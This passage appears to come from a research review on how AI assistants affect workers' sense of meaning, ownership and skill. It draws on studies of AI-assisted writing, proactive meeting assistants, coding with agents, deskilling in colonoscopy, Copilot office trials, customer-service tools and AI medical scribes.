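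People who use AI in similar ways can disagree about how it affects their achievement. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) summarises interviews by Kobiella and colleagues in which some workers felt more ownership because the AI built on their original ideas, while others felt they had achieved less because the work had become so easy.

### Which decisions people keep

An employer who wants staff to keep a sense of authorship when they work with AI needs to know whether staff should choose the idea, write the text, or do some of everything. Early research on AI and writing focused on output. Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment, for example, measured how much AI raised productivity in professional writing. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) kept the tool the same and varied how people divided the work with it.

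They asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. Each session lasted 105 minutes. On the second day, the researchers assigned each student at random to one of three arrangements:

- The AI came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited the story, and the student only approved or rejected what it produced.
- The student came up with the idea and the outline alone, then the AI drafted and edited, and the student approved or rejected the text.
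- The student and the AI worked together at every stage.

All three groups reported similar total times, so students who kept the creative decisions did not spend longer on the work. On average, students took 36 percent less time than on the first day. Drafting time fell by 69 percent and editing time rose, so their effort shifted from producing text to checking it. Because everyone wrote without AI first, some of the time saved may have come from practice.

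Stories fared worst when the AI led. Readers rated each story's overall quality from 1 to 7, and the change from the first day to the second was 0.43 points worse for students who only approved the AI's work than for those who collaborated with it throughout. It was 0.27 points worse than for students who did their own outlines, but that difference could be chance.

The satisfaction results point the same way but are less certain than the paper's summary suggests. On the second day, students who only approved the AI's work were less satisfied than the other two groups with the writing process and with the AI's help. They also felt more constrained. Their rating of whether the process was flexible enough to achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 out of 7 after writing alone to 4.31 after approving the AI's work, and neither of the other groups showed a comparable fall. But when Hosanagar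 and Ahn compared how much each group had changed since the first day, the differences between groups were small enough that they could have been due to chance. That comparison is fairer because it accounts for students who give high or low scores to everything.

The students' essays about the experience are a closer measure of ownership. Some students who had only approved the AI's work wrote that they felt "super removed from the content of the story" or were "far from proud of" it. Hosanagar and Ahn had a language model code 270 essays for ten themes, and a person independently coded a fifth of them as a check. Students who had only approved the AI's work expressed less pride in their stories and less sense of partnership with the AI. After a correction for testing ten themes at once, the difference in partnership remained statistically significant, but the difference in pride narrowly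 missed significance. Explicit complaints about losing authorship did not differ clearly between the groups, which is surprising if authorship was what the students missed.

Students who had only planned their stories were about as proud as those who had collaborated throughout. Wu and colleagues suggest the reverse of what the planning students did, with AI outlining a performance review and the manager filling it in. The experiment gives no reason to insist on either order. People may need to do a substantial part of the work, but any of several parts may be enough. Fiction writers make much of the creative choice in the idea and the outline, while a manager writing a performance review may make the important decisions when describing a particular incident.

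The stories were also more alike when students used AI. On a measure of similarity in meaning where identical texts score 1, stories that students wrote alone averaged 0.65 and AI-led stories averaged 0.78. The other two arrangements fell in between, and the planners' stories were the more varied of the two. *The convergence paradox* argues that people feel less ownership when they think everyone with the same tool is producing much the same thing. The students worked separately and had little reason to notice the similarity, but a grant writer who reads other charities' applications might notice it.

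Hosanagar and Ahn deliberately made the approving role extreme by telling students in that group not to offer ideas at any stage, so some of the frustration may have come from having to keep quiet. Few employers would impose such a rule, but a target of forty approved drafts a day could have much the same effect.

### AI that takes the initiative

Workers don't always choose when to use AI. Some assistants wait for a question, while others interrupt with a suggestion or begin the work unasked. To study the effects of this difference and of the AI's competence, Ghosh and colleagues made four videos of an office meeting. In the videos, a team leader and three colleagues discuss ordinary matters such as holiday plans, with an AI device called TAI on the table in front of the leader. TAI gives either good or poor advice, and either waits to be asked or keeps volunteering its opinion.

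Fifty people watched all four videos. Half were supervisors in real life and answered as the leader, and the other half answered as team members. They rated the leader's job from 1 to 5 on each of Hackman and Oldham's five characteristics, so the combined motivating score could range from 1 to 125. The table shows the average scores, with self-efficacy on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How TAI behaved | Motivating score, as leader | Motivating score, as team | Autonomy, as leader | Self-efficacy, as leader |
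|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor advice, waits | 46.0 | 48.3 | 3.76 | 4.55 |
| Poor advice, volunteers it | 43.9 | 41.1 | 3.73 | 3.87 |
| Good advice, waits | 50.2 | 40.8 | 3.71 | 5.79 |
| Good advice, volunteers it | 21.5 | 18.1 | 2.44 | 4.21 |

People answering as the leader had the highest motivating score, and by far the most confidence in their own abilities, when the assistant was competent and waited to be asked. When a competent assistant took the initiative, their motivating score fell by more than half and their autonomy dropped by over a point. An incompetent assistant that kept interrupting annoyed them but barely affected their autonomy, perhaps because someone still had to overrule it.

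Much of the fall from 50.2 to 21.5 comes from multiplying the ratings. The sum of the leaders' five average ratings falls by 25 percent, and the average of the three ratings that the model ties to meaning falls from 3.44 to 2.79, which is still a large change for a difference in manners.

But participants in this study only imagined working with TAI. They pictured themselves as a leader whose assistant, a loudspeaker in a decorated pot, kept answering questions in front of the team, so some of their reaction may have been embarrassment. A private suggestion in a document might bother people much less. The sample was also small, with twenty-five people answering from each point of view, though the drop was similar for both.

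Ghosh and colleagues also summarise a study by Sadeghian and colleagues (2024), which found that AI made work more meaningful when it acted as a teammate and less meaningful when it acted as a superior. An AI that takes the initiative probably makes work less meaningful by changing who seems to be in charge. But people don't always mind when AI directs the work. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that people felt more capable and more satisfied when an AI delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew it was delegating. An AI that gives people the tasks they are good at may take away some choice but still leave them feeling useful.

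### From short tasks to jobs

These experiments agree on the direction of the effect, but it could be larger or smaller in a job. The most important difference may be that nobody needed the participants' texts. Most of the meaning of the students' stories had to come from writing them, so much of it was lost when the students no longer did the writing. The grant writer also cares about the patients. If half of the meaning of an application comes from its significance and half from authorship, losing a fifth of the meaning from authorship would reduce the total by only a tenth.

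Half-hour experiments can't show whether checking an AI's drafts becomes more or less meaningful over time. People may get used to reviewing, take pride in catching errors that others miss, and learn to steer the assistant until its drafts follow their own thinking. They may also find the hundredth draft duller to check than the first, or gradually lose the skill they need to check well.

The results may also depend on the age of the models. Students working with GPT-3.5 complained that its stories were generic and flat, and far better models have since replaced it. Hosanagar and Ahn still expect the differences in satisfaction to last, because people want to exercise judgement however good the tool is. That seems plausible for passive use, but the students were frustrated partly because they had to approve bad work, and a better model would remove that cause.

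Better AI would also make the reviewer less useful. If the grant writer finds a serious mistake in one draft out of five, checking is clearly worthwhile, and the writer can point to the applications it saved. If a later model makes such a mistake in one draft out of five hundred, the writer may go years without finding one. Checking may still be worth doing if a single false claim could ruin the charity, but from day to day it will feel pointless. Better AI could therefore make reviewing both more pleasant and less meaningful, much as copying did in Lee and Yin's experiment.

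### Supervising agents on long tasks

More hopefully, someone who directs a team of AI agents on long tasks might lose ownership of each paragraph or function but gain it over a whole product that they could never have made alone. An architect who never lays a brick can still feel that a building is theirs. Task identity would then rise, because the person directing the agents would see a large piece of work through from idea to result.

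The students who only planned their stories provide some support for this. They left all the drafting and editing to AI and took about as much pride in the result as students who had worked on every stage. *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, a study of students' accounts of learning with AI, also found that people could keep a sense of ownership without producing everything themselves, when they set the goals, evaluated what the AI produced, revised it in their own voice and could explain the finished work.

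A supervisor of agents can easily set goals and can evaluate results, at least by testing whether they work. Explaining the finished work is harder. The agent builder who had written no code for six months was probably still submitting nearly 800 lines every working day, and someone who also plans, tests and attends meetings can't know every line well. An architect doesn't know every brick either, but can usually explain why each wall is where it is. A supervisor isn't in that position if the agent made the design decisions.

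The length of the task matters for the same reason. A student's outline guided a 1,000-word story, so the student had made a fair share of the decisions in it. A page of instructions to an agent might guide work that would take a skilled person several days, and the agent would make thousands of decisions that the instructions don't cover. To keep the same share of the decisions, the supervisor would have to return at intervals to choose between designs or change course, which would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

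Coding agents are also competent and act on their own initiative, the combination that produced the lowest scores in the videos of TAI. But TAI intruded on a discussion the leader was running, while an agent usually takes initiative within an assignment a person has given it. A developer who decides what to build and leaves the method to the agent is much like the students who planned their stories. If the agent also proposes what to build next and the developer agrees, the developer is more like the students who only approved.

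How meaningful work feels when AI agents do the building depends largely on who writes their instructions. In many companies, a product manager decides what the software should do and a developer decides how to build it. If agents take over the building, the product manager may feel more like an author than before. A developer who passes the manager's specification to an agent and approves the result has lost the part of the work that used to be theirs. Developers could regain some of it if companies let them write specifications too, but a company would need fewer people to write specifications than it once needed to write code.

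## What workers practise, learn and forget

Developers who leave the coding to AI agents stop practising it. They may get better at writing specifications and worse at writing code, and they may take on projects they would never have tried alone. AI can therefore widen or narrow the range of skills a person uses at work.

Suppose the hospital charity's grant writer has always left budgets to a colleague in finance. With the AI assistant, the writer can draw up the budget without that colleague, so the job now includes another kind of task. But skill variety rises only if the writer has to learn something about budgeting, which won't happen if they just ask the assistant for a budget and paste it in.

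Workers' sense of competence can also change separately from their skill. The writer might feel more capable because the budgets look professional, or get worse at drafting without noticing. Most research on AI and skill measures what people can do, not how meaningful they find their work, so any conclusion about meaning is an inference that assumes people notice the change and care about it.

### New kinds of work at Anthropic

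For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, and they estimated that they would never have done 27 percent of that Claude-assisted work without it. The extra work included experiments, small tools and fixes for minor annoyances.

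Many of them worked outside their training. Engineers built screens for users, though they normally write the parts of a program that users never see, and researchers made their own data visualisations. One engineer surprised the company's designers with a complex interface and told them, "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it." The engineer had taken on a new kind of task but took no credit for the skill involved. Others thought they were learning faster because they could try out more ideas.

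They also described what they no longer practised. Someone who tracks down a difficult fault by hand learns how the system works by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant to the fault. Claude often goes straight to the fault, so the engineer doesn't learn this. One person used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer teammates' questions from memory, but now had to ask AI.

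Colleagues also helped each other less. One employee sent 80 to 90 percent of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked questions less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. About half reported no change in how their teams worked together. Where these conversations disappear, the loss could matter more for meaning than the loss of coding practice. In the European survey data, support from bosses and colleagues had about four times as strong a link to meaning as competence did.

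Anthropic sells Claude, its staff benefit when Claude does well, and their answers were not anonymous. All this tends to make answers more favourable, so the complaints are easier to believe than the 50 percent average productivity gain that staff reported. But Anthropic quotes most of the complaints without counting them, and the 53 people it interviewed were the first to respond and may have had unusually strong opinions. The study can therefore show that some engineers miss writing code, but not how many do.

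### Learning with AI help

A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gives better evidence about learning. Their research also came from Anthropic, though its main result does not favour AI. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

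The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, a slightly larger gap. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could be chance. The scores differed most on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

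Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| What participants did with the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check the code or fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
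| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who asked AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and took two and a half minutes longer than those who had AI write everything. These groups were tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. But the pattern resembles the difference between collaborating and copying in Lee and Yin's writing experiment.

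The quiz tested knowledge of Trio, and neither it nor the survey afterwards asked whether the work felt worthwhile. In the survey, people without AI thought they had learned more, while both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks. Participants were also working as fast as they could, for a flat fee, with a library they might never use again. Someone learning a tool for their own job has more reason to ask how it works, unless they are on a tight deadline.

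Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because people using agents don't have to think as much about what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot, but it tested whether people understood their own code, which is not quite the same as learning a general skill. In the study, 54 computer science students built a game similar to noughts and crosses, some with an agent that edited the code directly and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished sooner and made fewer mistakes, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their game with only the chatbot, students who had used the agent did not do much better than the rest, even though they started from better code. They knew they understood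 less and still preferred the agent.

AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that a week after learning with a code generator, beginners working without it did at least as well as those who had never had one. The beginners who had used the generator had also modified code by hand between the AI-assisted tasks, which may have given them the practice they needed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that results vary a lot with how people use the AI, and that nobody has shown that AI erodes learning on a large scale.

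Easy access to AI help may still be a problem. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once they no longer had it. At work, AI help is usually free and always available.

### Endoscopists without their AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before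 it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they did so in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they performed without it. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Doctors who get used to the AI's markers may search less actively. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes moved across less of the screen when the AI was on.

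But this was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the fall. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect how much they found.

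A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no reliable change between the first and last periods in either group. The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they used it, but they don't seem to have learned much from it, although some did so few examinations in the last period that the trial could have missed a modest effect.

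Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the Polish doctors had only got out of the habit of searching carefully, they might have regained it after they stopped using AI altogether. The AI also hadn't measurably helped the Norwegian experts, so they may never have relied on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

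None of the researchers asked the doctors how they felt about their work. A doctor may not know that their detection rate has fallen unless the clinic reports it, so they could feel as competent as ever while their patients are worse off.

In *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI*, Wen, Lei and Liu (2025) come closer to measuring how competent workers feel. They surveyed 1,108 employees of six companies three times over a year. Employees who were more dependent on AI at the start were less confident in their abilities at work six months later and less engaged after a year. The difference in confidence accounted for about 40 percent of the link between dependence and engagement. But the questions about dependence came from a smartphone addiction scale and covered feelings such as anxiety without AI, so they measured a troubled relationship with AI more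 than ordinary use. The first survey also did not measure confidence, so employees who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to become dependent.

### Beginners and experts

The same tool can make a beginner feel competent and make an expert's skill stand out less. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot. With the agent, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the games because almost everyone did well, but it still predicted who understood the code. A manager who looked only at these games could not have picked out the experts, whose advantage would have shown only when someone had to explain or repair the code. Field studies of call-centre workers also find that novices gain the most from AI.

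The competence a beginner gains with AI may not last. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes a developer who submitted mostly AI-written code in their first month and then could not explain its structure to reviewers. Until then, the developer might have felt capable. Beginners who use AI as a teacher may do better. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later independent work, but the study included only six doctors.

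Experts may lose more of what they enjoyed about their work than less experienced workers do. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) had 48 programmers rate 26 activities and experiences twice, once for programming with AI and once without. With AI, the programmers reported less deep focus, less control over the code, fewer technical conversations with colleagues and more switching between tasks. The differences were larger among those with at least five years' experience.

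That contrast between experience groups is shaky, because only 14 people had less than five years' experience, and 12 of them had programmed without AI for two years at most, so they had little to compare it with. This also suggests that some of the loss may be limited to one generation. Someone who has never spent an afternoon absorbed in writing code by hand may not miss it, though they may also never find out that they would have loved it.

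For some experienced developers, the loss affects how they see themselves. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes people who had seen writing code as proof of their ability and now wondered what their expertise amounted to. An Anthropic engineer with 25 years' experience said that feeling competent at programming was a core part of professional satisfaction. But experienced developers don't all react this way. A developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) had been coding for almost 30 years and wanted never to write another line of code.

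### Whether new skills can replace the old ones

Directing AI takes skill. A workshop summary by Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025), *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, suggests that deciding what to delegate, dividing up a task and judging the results may be a new kind of expertise. In Hackman and Oldham's model, these abilities count towards skill variety as much as writing code does, so a developer who replaces three old skills with three new ones has as much skill variety as before.

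Employers will pay for the new skills if they are useful and hard to find. To be a source of meaning, the skills must also feel worthwhile to use, which depends on what the worker valued before. One Anthropic engineer had expected to be scared or bored by now, but found that the pleasure had come from what the code could do, not from writing it. For this engineer, specifying and judging are better skills because they produce more results. A developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* saw software as a craft and asked, "What is my value by only defining some tasks." For someone like that, the new skills might earn the same salary and still be a poor replacement for the old ones.

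Some evidence suggests that the second reaction is common. Mali and colleagues cite a survey of 481 programmers, who enjoyed building new features more than any other activity and were least willing to hand it over. At Anthropic, building new features rose from 14 to 37 percent of Claude Code use in the six months to August 2025. Developers seem to be using agents more for the work they liked best, though not necessarily the work they found most meaningful.

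*Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) describes a developer who grieved for the loss of deep immersion and compared working with agents to air traffic control, with its constant interruptions. The paper argues that the craft has "changed shape" rather than disappeared. The comparison supports that argument because air traffic control is highly skilled and lives depend on it, so a job can lack immersion and still have plenty of skill and significance. It also supports the developer's sense of loss, because coordinating agents on a minor update brings the interruptions even though no lives depend on the work.

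The new skills may also depend on the old ones. An Anthropic security engineer recognised that one of Claude's proposals was clever but dangerous, and attributed this judgement to experience. Programmers have handed low-level work to software before, and engineers at Anthropic had different views of the result. One was glad to have learned such work but did not find it emotionally important to keep doing it. Another said that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of how programs handle memory. Agents may take away more, because they make many design decisions themselves, whereas the earlier software carried out decisions a programmer had already made. Someone who has never made such decisions may find it hard to judge them well, and so may never feel that they have mastered the new job.

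None of these studies measured whether people find specifying and judging work as meaningful as building things themselves. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve problems by hand that they know Claude could solve, to keep their skills sharp. Employers have a reason to pay for this practice if it makes engineers better at supervising Claude, but engineers may have to do it outside working hours if it only makes the job feel more like their own.

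## Field studies of AI assistants

Unlike short experiments, studies inside companies and hospitals usually follow people for weeks or months in the jobs they already hold. But they seldom measure whether people find the work worthwhile. Many record only time or output, and others measure related outcomes, such as mood, burnout or how many people quit.

In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported that materials scientists became less satisfied with their work after their company introduced AI. This result is widely cited, but it is not evidence, because MIT disowned the paper in 2025.

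### Office workers with Copilot

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months each, between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs, and could choose whether to use it.

Workers who received Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those who didn't, an average that includes people who hardly used it. Dillon and colleagues estimate that workers who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31 percent of their email time. In the abstract on Microsoft's website, they report 6,000 workers and a saving of 3 hours. Regular users answered about as many email conversations as before, but in less time. They also gained almost four hours a week of email-free time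 in blocks of at least 30 minutes, and spent about 50 fewer minutes on email outside working hours.

Little else changed. People used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else, for example to get a summary, but they spent as long in meetings as before. They seem to have finished co-written documents faster, but they didn't take charge of more documents.

Dillon and colleagues think workers changed the habits they could change alone. Workers can clear their inboxes however they like, but everyone in a meeting has to agree to shorten it, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. The trial couldn't test this explanation well. People who had more colleagues with Copilot did not change their habits much more than others, but even on their teams, an average of only 37 percent of coworkers had it.

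The trial measured behaviour, not how meaningful people found their work. Microsoft's logs show when someone opened an email, but not what it said or how the person felt about answering it. The formula for average task meaning, M, gives an idea of how much the saved time might raise it. Suppose a regular user works 40 hours a week, rates email 3 out of 10 and spends the 3.6 saved hours on work rated 7. M then rises by 3.6/40 × (7 − 3) = 0.36. With the same ratings, it rises by 0.13 for the average person who received Copilot, who saved only 1.3 hours. But the logs can't show whether people spent the saved time on more meaningful work or on tasks such as expense claims.

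Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but random assignment makes the email result fairly trustworthy. The tool's age is a better reason for caution, because in 2023 and 2024 Copilot mostly summarised and drafted text, and few companies had changed anyone's responsibilities because of it. Use also varied between firms. The average worker with Copilot used it in 6 percent of weeks at one firm and 75 percent at another. A worker's firm predicted use better than their industry or earlier habits did, which suggests that training and management matter a great deal.

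People at the same firm can also see Copilot differently. A multinational gave 802 employees Copilot licences and surveyed them about their experience, and 357 responded. Some described it as a simple tool for getting tasks done faster, others as a smarter assistant, and others as something like an expert teammate. How employees found meaning in work they produced with Copilot depended on how much discretion they had over their tasks and how they saw their own role and expertise. These findings are mainly interpretations of written answers from fewer than half of the people with licences, so they can't show whether the work became more meaningful on average.

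An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble measured emotions instead. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals develop product ideas, either alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Those with AI reported more positive emotions, such as excitement, and fewer negative ones, such as frustration. Technical staff working without AI tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used AI. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues likewise conclude that AI can help teams work across disciplines.

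These emotions are better evidence of enjoyment than of meaning. In Lee and Yin's writing experiment, people who copied from AI enjoyed the task more but found it less meaningful, so people in a good mood after one day with AI could find their work either more or less meaningful. The effect on teamwork is also uncertain. One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it, which a company could take as a reason to let specialists try each other's work or to have people work alone.

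### Customer-service agents

Studies of customer service give better evidence about how other people treat a worker who has AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a large software company, where an AI assistant suggested what to say to customers. *Can Generative AI Really Make Work Better?* reports that agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. Less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more, and those with two months in the job did as well as agents without the assistant who had six. Experienced agents gained little, and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly.

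Customers also became politer and asked for a supervisor less often. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) adds that fewer agents quit, mainly because newer ones stayed.

These signs are promising, though none of them measures meaning. A customer who demands a supervisor implies that the agent isn't up to the job, so an agent who gets fewer of these demands may well feel more competent. But agents also know that the good answers came from the AI. A new agent might give it the credit, as the Anthropic engineer who impressed the company's designers did with Claude.

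Turnover is even harder to interpret. New agents might stay because they find the work more worthwhile, because customers shout at them less, or because they meet their targets sooner. All of these improve the job, but only the first clearly makes it more meaningful. The assistant may have affected experienced agents differently. It helped weaker agents communicate more like strong ones, which is good for customers but makes experts stand out less.

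*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service and a survey of agents. About 77 percent of the agents surveyed agreed that the AI's suggestions made them faster, 71 percent that the suggestions helped their work, and 67 percent that they improved the quality of their service. The survey covered motivation but not whether the work felt worthwhile.

Some software handles the easy enquiries by itself, whereas an assistant that suggests replies keeps the agent in every conversation. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describe research by Waardenburg on an organisation that automated its simpler customer-service tasks. Employees found more meaning in the emotional support that remained, but they had used the simple tasks to catch their breath, and without them the job felt psychologically heavy.

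This case shows a weakness in averaging the meaning of tasks. If an agent rates simple enquiries 3 and distressed customers 8, removing the simple enquiries raises M as long as both ratings stay the same. But the second rating may fall, because an exhausted agent may find the eighth distressed customer in a row less worthwhile than the first. Tasks with little meaning of their own can help workers find meaning in the rest by giving them a break.

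### Doctors with AI scribes

Doctors are the workers most likely to regain meaning through AI, because paperwork takes up so much of a job that most of them value. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites a study in which doctors spent 49 percent of the office day on records and desk work and 27 percent face to face with patients. They then spent another hour or two on records in the evening. An AI scribe records the conversation with the patient and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects and signs.

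Two randomised trials tested whether AI scribes help. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors to use one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual for two months. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial of 66 doctors and other practitioners in Wisconsin. They all eventually got a scribe called Abridge, but in random order, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

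Two larger projects only compared clinicians before and after they got a scribe. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, by Olson and colleagues, covered 263 clinicians in six health systems. The other, *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*, included a pilot at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The table shows the results of all four projects. The burnout figure for the Wisconsin trial comes from Gong and colleagues' review.

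| Study | Comparison | Exhaustion or burnout | Fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Random assignment, two months | Exhaustion lower by 0.32 points (DAX) and 0.23 points (Nabla) on a 0–4 scale | Not measured |
| Afshar and Baumann | Random starting order, 24 weeks | Burnout lower by 0.44 points on a 1–5 scale | No reliable change |
| Olson and colleagues | Before and after, 30 days | Clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% | Not measured |
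| Mass General Brigham pilot | Before and after, 42 days | Clinicians with burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% | Fulfilled clinicians rose from 34.0% to 37.4%, which could be chance |

Burnout or exhaustion fell in every study, although the result for Nabla narrowly missed statistical significance. The before-and-after figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because clinicians are most likely to volunteer for a scribe when they are fed up with paperwork, and some would have felt better a month later anyway. The randomised trials avoid this problem, but the doctors in them knew whether they had a scribe, and those who wanted one may have reported feeling better simply because they got one.

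The fulfilment column matters more for meaning. According to *Burnout in Radiation Oncology Physician Workforce*, the scale that Afshar and Baumann used covers meaningfulness and contribution as well as happiness, self-worth, satisfaction and feeling in control. Their trial therefore comes closest, of the field trials here, to testing whether an assistant makes work more meaningful. Consultant360 quotes the researchers' conclusion that the assistant "did not significantly increase professional fulfillment".

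In slides from the trial, the share of practitioners with high fulfilment, defined as a score of at least 4 out of 5, rose from 25.8 to 41.5 percent. A small change in scores can move many people past that threshold, and other things may have changed during the same months. The main analysis adjusted for those other changes, but it could miss a modest benefit because Afshar and Baumann designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.44 standard deviations. The scribe may have made the work slightly more fulfilling, but it reduced exhaustion much more.

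One reason may be that most doctors already find their work meaningful. In a survey of one American department of medicine, *The impact of organizational culture on professional fulfillment and burnout* found that 85 percent of respondents considered their work meaningful, while 32 percent met the criteria for burnout. Only 37 percent felt in control when dealing with difficult problems at work. A scribe can't restore much meaning for doctors who haven't lost it, but it can make their jobs easier to bear, which might keep some of them from leaving. Afshar and Baumann interviewed ten practitioners after the trial, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if they lost the scribe.

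### Attention to patients

AI scribes save doctors little time, so time savings may not fully explain the fall in exhaustion. In Lukac and colleagues' trial, Nabla reduced the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5 percent compared with doctors who had no scribe. DAX made no reliable difference to that time, yet exhaustion fell at least as much among its users. Doctors also used the scribes in only about a third of visits. In Wisconsin, the saving was about 20 minutes in an eight-hour day. Human scribes seem to save more. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a programme in two emergency departments where human scribes cut documentation time by 36 percent.

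Rebecca Mishuris, who led a larger study of AI scribes, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that savings of this size probably can't fully explain the fall in burnout. A likelier explanation is that doctors can pay attention to patients when they aren't typing. HealthDay's *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Linked to Reduction in Burnout* reports that clinicians in Olson and colleagues' study rated their ability to give patients undivided attention about 2 points higher on a 10-point scale after getting a scribe. In Wisconsin, patients described clinicians as more present and said that conversations went beyond the reason for their visit. Only 20 of the 856 invited patients took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

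If the change was in doctors' attention, scribes improve patient contact even though they don't perform it. In the formula, patient contact takes up about the same share of time, but doctors rate it more highly because they can do it properly. That would be a gain in task meaning, and the fulfilment scale might not detect it because it measures fulfilment from work as a whole.

None of this shows that patients get more of the doctor's time. In the study that Mishuris led, doctors with scribes saw half a patient more per week. The increase is small, and a doctor may want to use the saved time to see an extra patient. But a hospital could raise the number of appointments until the doctor has as little time for each patient as before, and more notes to check.

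Doctors who use an AI scribe also check text instead of producing it, the change that made students and office workers feel less like authors. It affects doctors differently, probably because few of them think of the note as their work. They examine the patient, decide what is wrong and choose the treatment, and the note records what they did. A psychiatrist who works out a diagnosis while writing might lose more by using a scribe. Doctors also still need to check the notes, since those in Lukac and colleagues' trial reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally".

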